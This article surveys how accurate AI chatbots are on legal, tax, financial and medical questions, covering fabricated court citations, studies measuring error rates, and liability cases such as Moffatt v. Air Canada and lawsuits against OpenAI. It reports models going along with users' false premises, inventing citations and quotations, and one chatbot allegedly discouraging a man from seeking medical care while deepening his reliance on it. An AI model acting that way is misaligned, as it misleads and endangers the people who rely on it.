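In June 2025 the High Court in London ruled on two cases together in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*. In the first, a barrister had cited five nonexistent cases on behalf of a homeless man who was suing his local council. She and the law center that instructed her had already been ordered to pay the council £2,000 each. In the second, a claim against a Qatari bank, 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. The solicitor had relied on research his client did with AI. The court referred the lawyers to their regulators and warned that such conduct could amount to contempt of court, but chose not to begin contempt proceedings.

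Elsewhere, the client has sometimes borne the loss. In January 2026, a court in Tel Aviv dismissed a claim after a lawyer cited a fabricated case. Judges also cite fabricated cases. An entry from the same month attributes four to a judge in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh.

### How often are the answers wrong?

Two studies by Stanford researchers and colleagues measured error rates. In *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), Dahl, Magesh and colleagues asked general-purpose models specific questions about randomly chosen US federal cases, such as which judge wrote the opinion. GPT-3.5 hallucinated 69% of the time and Llama 2 88%. Law360 Canada reported that the models also often failed to correct a user's false assumption about the law and did not always detect their own hallucinations. Both weaknesses would be dangerous for someone like Schwartz, who asked ChatGPT to support a conclusion he had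 already chosen and then to confirm that its cases were real. The models tested are long out of date, and the percentages do not apply to current ones.

The second study, *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), by Magesh and colleagues, put more than 200 legal questions to three retrieval-based tools sold to lawyers. It appeared in the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* in 2025. The researchers counted an answer as accurate only if it was correct and its sources supported it. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it stated the law wrongly or cited a source for a claim the source did not support.

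The tools hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their answers. GPT-4, which worked without retrieval, did so in 43%. Retrieval therefore reduced errors but left many. The differences between the tools also depended on how much each one included in its answers. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and gave incomplete answers to 18%. Westlaw's tool was accurate on 41% and hallucinated most often, in one-third of its answers. Its answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, and a longer answer has more statements that can be wrong.

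The third tool, Ask Practical Law AI, shows why a hallucination rate can mislead when reported alone. Its rate was at the low end of the range, but 62% of its answers were incomplete and only 19% were accurate. Nearly half of its complete answers were wrong.

Retrieval works in two steps, and either can fail. First, the system searches for documents that seem relevant to the question. It may find a ruling from the wrong state, or one that a higher court has overturned. Then the language model writes an answer from those documents. It may misread them, for example by mistaking a losing party's argument for the court's decision, or add something they do not contain. Either way, the citation leads to a real case, which makes the answer look trustworthy.

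The Farris briefs contained errors of this second kind. The lawyer's office had used CoCounsel, an AI product from Westlaw, and the judges became suspicious partly because one file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results". The authorities they questioned were all real, but three quotations were fabricated. The brief also claimed that the court had reversed a harsher sentence in an earlier case, Washington, when the court had upheld it. The lawyer had spent six hours working on CoCounsel's draft of the main brief, and no court had disciplined him in a 40-year career.

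The percentages in *Hallucination-Free?* describe products as they were in 2024, and newer versions may be better. The lawyer in Farris acquired CoCounsel in August 2025, so his case shows that such errors continued after the study, but not how common they are.

The databases behind these tools can also take in false material. Castel attached the fake Varghese opinion to his ruling as a warning, and both Westlaw and Lexis imported its text and added links to the citations in it. They replaced the text with an image within days, according to UNC Law Library.

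### Do rules and citation checkers work?

In 2024, the American Bar Association, the largest US lawyers' organization, issued Formal Opinion 512, which calls on the lawyers who manage a firm to set clear policies for using generative AI. The opinion gives no fixed standard for checking AI answers because the amount of checking needed depends on the tool and the task. Lawyers already had to check their filings under Rule 11 of the federal rules, which Castel applied in Mata. Anyone who signs a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into its legal claims.

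Courts disagree about whether they need a further rule. The Fifth Circuit considered requiring lawyers and self-represented people to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had checked its output. It dropped the idea after many commenters pointed out that existing rules already required accuracy. But in May 2026, Florida's Supreme Court amended its rules to require filings to include a verification that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately.

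There is little evidence that any of these measures prevents errors. Pfefferkorn observed in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that the problem had persisted despite court orders, ethics opinions and training courses. The number of entries for US lawyers in Charlotin's database rose nearly fifteenfold in the year after the American Bar Association issued its opinion. This does not prove that the opinion failed, because lawyers were probably using AI more, and the number might have risen faster without the opinion. Florida's rule is too recent to judge from these figures.

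A warning does not always deter the lawyer who receives it. In June 2025 a judge found that the lawyer in Fletcher had acted recklessly in another case, but did not fine her. She swore that her firm had taken steps to reinforce diligence and candor. About three months later, she filed the brief with the 16 fabricated quotations.

Automated citation checkers address the problem more directly. The simplest kind looks up each citation in a legal database and flags any it cannot find. It would catch most of the fake cases in Mata but none of the questioned citations in Farris, because those authorities exist. A checker that also compares quotations with the original text could catch the three invented quotations. Detecting the false claim about Washington would require determining what the court decided, which is the kind of reading that the retrieval tools got wrong.

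Charlotin has built a checker called PelAIkan, and his database contains slight evidence that it can help. In a January 2026 Kansas case, the court had not established whether a self-represented man's brief contained hallucinations. PelAIkan found at least two, along with several misrepresentations. This is one success reported by the tool's own developer, and it doesn't show how many errors PelAIkan misses or how often it flags genuine citations.

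A checker also helps only if the user acts on the result. Schwartz searched for Varghese himself and could not find it. He testified that he thought the case might be unpublished or hard to access, and he did not tell the court that his search had failed.

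## How accurate is financial advice from chatbots, and who is liable when any advice is wrong?

Most of the evidence on chatbots' financial advice comes from tests with invented customers, and there is much less evidence of actual losses than in medicine or law. This is because usually only the saver sees a wrong answer about a savings account, and they may never find out it was wrong, whereas an opponent and a judge can look up a fake citation in a court filing.

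### Everyday money questions

In 2026 the British consumer organization Which? asked the free versions of five AI tools 15 common questions on subjects such as pensions, debt and mortgages, and marked each answer out of 20 for accuracy. Gemini averaged 67%, Microsoft's Copilot 66%, Google's AI Overviews 61%, and ChatGPT and Perplexity 58% each. These percentages are average marks, not the share of answers that were correct. All five tools explained fairly accurately how homeowners can release cash from their property. They did worse on facts that change. Copilot and AI Overviews gave capital gains tax rates that had been out of date since October 2024, and ChatGPT named a savings product that does not exist.

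Google objected that 15 questions are not a representative sample, and OpenAI reported that its own test, with web search on, produced different results. The sample is too small to rank the tools.

Chatbots may also fail to correct a user's mistake, as they did in the legal tests. Laughlin's *Can you trust AI?* describes an earlier Which? test, from 2025, that asked how to invest "my £25k annual Isa allowance". The annual allowance for an ISA, a British account with tax-free returns, is £20,000. ChatGPT answered without pointing out the error, and Which? found that Copilot did the same.

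Mind Matters (2025) published a test of four models, now superseded, which Al-Sibai identifies as ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek-V2, Grok 3 Beta and Gemini 2. One of the 12 questions was whether to buy a $999.99 television through a rent-to-own plan at $175.50 a month for 12 months. All four gave flawed answers. The payments total $2,106, so someone who had the cash but signed up because of a flawed answer would lose $1,106. If the first payment falls a month after the purchase, the buyer is in effect borrowing at 166% a year. The same models correctly explained a way around the limit on tax-free gifts, which is standard advice online.

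### Taxes

Errors are easier to count in tax returns because each return has a correct answer. *TaxCalcBench* (2025), from the company Column Tax, gave models all the information needed for 51 simplified US federal returns. The best model calculated fewer than a third of them correctly. In a New York Times test described in The Star's *A word to the wise* (2026), Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok worked on eight fictional returns and missed the correct refund or bill by more than $2,000 on average. They did better when the reporters sorted every item by tax form beforehand, but most people who need help with a return could not do that.

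Woock's *What AI Gets Right (and Very Wrong) About Taxes* describes a 2026 test in which three testers each put seven questions to ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity. The chatbots did almost perfectly on the three questions taken from a practice quiz for tax professionals. On the open-ended questions, some answers were wrong by nearly $3,000 about the standard deduction, the amount of income a filer can leave untaxed. If the figure was too low, a filer in the 22% tax bracket who used it would overpay by up to $660. Woock thought the fictional filers in the test would probably have been fine, because tax software or an accountant would catch such errors before they reached a tax return. Bad advice on long-term tax planning is more dangerous, because the error may not surface for years and may then be impossible to undo.

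Newer models calculate much better. Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench* (2026), updated in September, gives models research tools and tests them on 193 questions, mostly about US corporate tax. Calculation was the easiest category for nearly every model, with a top score of 88%. Claude Fable 5.1 had the best overall score, 77.6%, but only 49.2% of its answers met every requirement on the experts' checklists. GPT-6 Astra, which wrote the shortest answers, met every requirement only 20.7% of the time, and Vals AI attributes this to omissions more than to false statements. An AI judge graded the answers. The questions are also far harder than an ordinary taxpayer's, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often a household would get a wrong answer.

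### Investment advice

Researchers can judge investment advice, which has no single correct answer, by whether following it would leave people better off than what they do now. For *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) had 1,000 US adults write their own requests for advice, then simulated the lifetimes of people who followed GPT-5.2's answers. Most respondents would have moved closer to what economic theory recommends by holding diversified stock funds, shifting away from stocks after age 45 and building up savings. Nearly all the simulated people had more than $10,000 by age 30, while many respondents of all ages had little saved. The model also made mistakes by the same standard, such as telling people who had lost their jobs to cut spending sharply even when they had enough savings to avoid it.

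The quality of the advice depended partly on the question. *What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice* (Blumberg, 2026) found that people with low financial literacy gave the model less information, and that following its answers left them nearly $50,000 poorer by age 60 in the simulation. Users in the Oxford medical trial also left out facts that the model needed. However, part of the financial gap arose because the model recommended fewer stocks to people with low financial literacy, and a smaller but safer portfolio may suit some of them.

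Chatbots' advice can also depend too much on how people describe their tolerance for risk. People often answer that question differently when asked again. In *Same Person, Different Advice*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 800 real household profiles and varied only that answer. Changing it moved the recommended share of stocks by 24 to 35 percentage points. For someone with $100,000 to invest, that is at least $24,000 moved into or out of stocks. Repeating an identical prompt moved the share by no more than 4.2 points on average, so randomness in the models explains little of the change.

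Stating the user's gender or race sometimes changes the advice too. Choukhmane and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 recommended more stocks when they labeled the same prompt as coming from a man, but labels for race made almost no difference. The University of Georgia's *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?* describes a smaller study of seven chatbots, in which ChatGPT, Copilot and DeepSeek advised women and African Americans to keep larger emergency funds. The researchers still judged the advice sound overall.

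None of these studies followed a real person who acted on the advice and lost money. They show that errors are common enough to matter, but not how often people act on a wrong answer or how much it costs them.

### Who pays when a company's chatbot is wrong?

Courts hold lawyers responsible for false citations because lawyers must check what they file. A customer who relies on a company's own chatbot is in a different position. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia issued the best-known ruling on such a case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in February 2024.

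Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares, which are discounts for people traveling because of a death in the family. It suggested that he could buy a ticket at full price and apply for the discount afterward. Another page on Air Canada's website stated that he could not. He claimed the difference between the two fares for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving someone false information that they reasonably rely on to their cost. Barry Sookman (2024), a Canadian technology lawyer, sets out the five things Moffatt had to show:

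| Moffatt had to show that | The tribunal's finding |
|---|---|
| Air Canada owed him a duty of care | It did, because it was selling him a service |
| The information was untrue or misleading | The chatbot gave him inaccurate information about the fare |
| Air Canada had been negligent | It had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate |
| He reasonably relied on the information | Customers need not check one part of a website against another |
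| His reliance caused a loss | He would not have flown at the last minute had he known he must pay full fare |

Air Canada argued that Moffatt had not followed the proper procedure and could have found the correct rule elsewhere on its site. It also suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline is responsible for everything on its website, whether it appears on a fixed page or in a chat. Deneys, a law firm, reports that the tribunal awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

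The ruling is weaker authority on language models than its fame suggests. The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts. Air Canada gave no information about how its chatbot worked and did not appear to rely on any terms of use, so the tribunal never considered whether careful testing or a disclaimer might have protected it. Sookman later added, citing National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentations*, that Air Canada had not used AI to develop the chatbot. The principle that companies are responsible for their automated systems is much older than chatbots, and nothing in the tribunal's reasoning would exempt a language model. But negligence could be harder to prove with a language model than with a false script, which is an identifiable mistake by the airline. An airline that tested its model well could argue that it took reasonable care even though the model gave a false answer.

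New York City's MyCity chatbot gave worse advice, but public criticism and a budget gap led to its shutdown. The city launched it in fall 2023 to help business owners understand local rules. In 2024, two news organizations tested it and found that it told employers they could take a cut of their workers' tips, and told shops they could refuse cash, which a city law forbids. It also suggested that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with federal housing vouchers. The Markup (2024) reported that Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small business, had mentioned the Air Canada case at a panel and said, "That can't happen to government."

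New York City kept its chatbot for business owners online, limited what it would answer and added a warning not to use its responses as legal or professional advice. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and said it cost around half a million dollars. By February 4 the city had taken it down, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). The reporting documents advice that would have been illegal to follow, but does not identify a business that was fined for following it.

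A company can also be liable for what it claims about its product, even if nobody proves that a particular answer was wrong. DoNotPay sold subscriptions to a service it called "the world's first robot lawyer". In September 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer and had not hired lawyers to check its quality. In January 2025, the FTC finalized an order requiring DoNotPay to pay $193,000, warn people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023, and stop making such claims without evidence. The company settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*. This kind of case is of little use against a company that tells users its chatbot makes mistakes and does not replace a professional.

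### Suits against developers

OpenAI, which both develops and deploys ChatGPT, now faces lawsuits over the chatbot's advice. Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a San Francisco court on July 22, 2026, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026). He alleges that he spent months asking ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, about symptoms including dizziness and unstable blood pressure. He claims it told him to rest at home in a recliner and to seek professional help only after eight to ten more episodes (Quartz, 2026). He then nearly died of a pulmonary embolism, in which blood clots block arteries in the lungs.

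In Tech Justice Law's *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care*, the pastor's lawyers also say that ChatGPT appealed to his religious identity and deepened his reliance on it. The suit makes eight legal claims, including negligence and breaches of California's consumer protection and privacy laws. It also accuses OpenAI of practicing medicine without a license and of designing a defective product.

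These allegations remain unproven. OpenAI says ChatGPT is not intended to replace medical professionals. Winters would have to show that the advice caused his injury, not just that it was bad. According to FindLaw, he claims that one of his doctors blamed the embolism on the long rest in the recliner. If the doctor confirms this, it would be stronger evidence than an argument that he might have seen a physician sooner. His complaint also describes the conversations in detail, whereas the physicians in the bromide case had no chat log.

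The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT's 'dangerous' medical advice* describes the suit as reportedly the first to claim that a general-purpose chatbot gave harmful medical advice. An earlier suit made a similar claim. In May 2026, the family of Samuel Nelson, a college student, sued OpenAI, alleging that he died of an overdose after ChatGPT recommended a combination of drugs (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*, 2026).

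In law, the insurer Nippon has sued OpenAI over an opponent's use of ChatGPT, as ABA Journal describes in *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*. Nippon alleges that a woman used ChatGPT to file 21 motions against it and then to start a new lawsuit, and it wants OpenAI held responsible for the resulting harm. OpenAI says the complaint has no merit. Its usage policies prohibit legal or medical advice without a licensed professional, and a court may have to decide whether that term protects OpenAI when ChatGPT gives such advice anyway.

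### Should developers have a duty to tell the truth?

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, argue that existing law leaves a gap around "careless speech", meaning confident answers that contain subtle errors, oversimplifications or misleading references. Such answers may harm no identifiable person who could sue, but over time they could degrade what a society knows. The few duties to tell the truth in EU law mostly bind particular professions, sectors or public institutions. Developers decide how to weigh truth against other aims, such as being helpful and attracting customers, and the researchers think the law should require them to give truth more weight.

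They propose that developers of general-purpose models, and those who build commercial products from them, should have a legal duty to minimize careless speech. Developers would have to align their models with reliable sources, use a wider range of sources and involve the public through open, democratic processes. As a precedent, they cite a German federal court ruling that held Google liable when the autocomplete system it had built produced defamatory suggestions, even though Google had not written them itself.

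The hardest problem is deciding what counts as true. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that eliminating falsehoods before release would require checking a model against an exhaustive, widely accepted body of knowledge, which does not exist. Someone would have to settle disputed questions, and a regulator with that power could suppress minority views that later prove correct. Democratic consultation would not remove this danger, because a majority can also be wrong.

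This objection is much weaker for the errors in this section, because nobody disputes the size of the ISA allowance or whether a New York shop may refuse cash. A duty limited to settled facts in medicine, law and finance would avoid most of the problem, but it would be far narrower than the proposed duty and would miss many harmful omissions, such as failing to warn that bromide is poisonous.

### What regulators require now

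US financial rules mostly apply to financial firms. In June 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a report on banks' chatbots, warning that a bank could break consumer protection law if its chatbot gave customers wrong information. The report created no new rule, and it did not extend the bureau's authority to general-purpose chatbots that answer questions about loans.

The Securities and Exchange Commission proposed a rule in July 2023 for brokers and investment advisers that use predictive analytics to guide investors. The rule would have required these firms to eliminate or neutralize any conflict of interest that put their interests ahead of the investor's. The commission withdrew the proposal in June 2025. The rule would not have addressed the accuracy of advice, and it would have covered a chatbot's developer only if the developer was itself a broker or adviser. Chatbot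 advice could still involve conflicts of interest. Blumberg reports that the models in the Stanford and MIT study often recommended particular companies' funds without being asked, and that de Silva worries developers may have an incentive to promote certain products.

A review commissioned by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has considered whether consumers should be able to get compensation from AI firms for inaccurate advice. According to Which?, they cannot yet get it.

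Health guidance addresses general-purpose models more directly, but the broadest of it, from the World Health Organization (WHO), is voluntary. In January 2024 WHO issued more than 40 recommendations on large multimodal models, which can handle images and other data as well as text. The recommendations include patients' use of these models to investigate symptoms, so they cover general-purpose chatbots.

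The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. Congress exempted some decision-support software, and the FDA revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026. To qualify, software must support a health professional who can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Patients usually lack the training to do this, so the exemption does not cover a tool that gives them the same recommendations. The distinction depends on professionals using their own judgment, and the experiments on physicians' overreliance give some reason to doubt that they will.

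Whether a general-purpose chatbot outside the exemption is a medical device depends on its intended use. This is one reason OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT does not replace professionals matters. The statement may become harder to rely on as the company adds health features. CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* (2026) reports that OpenAI introduced a dedicated space for sharing medical records in July 2026.

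Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them and, for the most powerful models, to assess and reduce serious risks. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for requiring chatbots to make clear to users that they are dealing with AI. Neither rule requires chatbots to answer medical or financial questions correctly. The stricter rules for high-risk systems cover emergency patient triage and many AI medical devices, but a general-purpose chatbot does not become high-risk merely because someone asks it about chest pain. The Act originally applied those rules mainly from August 2026 and August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

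The EU's revised Product Liability Directive may matter more to a person who has already been harmed. It treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. An injured person must prove that a defect caused the injury, but does not have to prove negligence. The directive excludes purely financial losses, so it would not help someone who overpaid tax on a chatbot's advice. It also does not treat information as a product, so courts will have to decide whether a dangerous answer is a defect in the software or only information.
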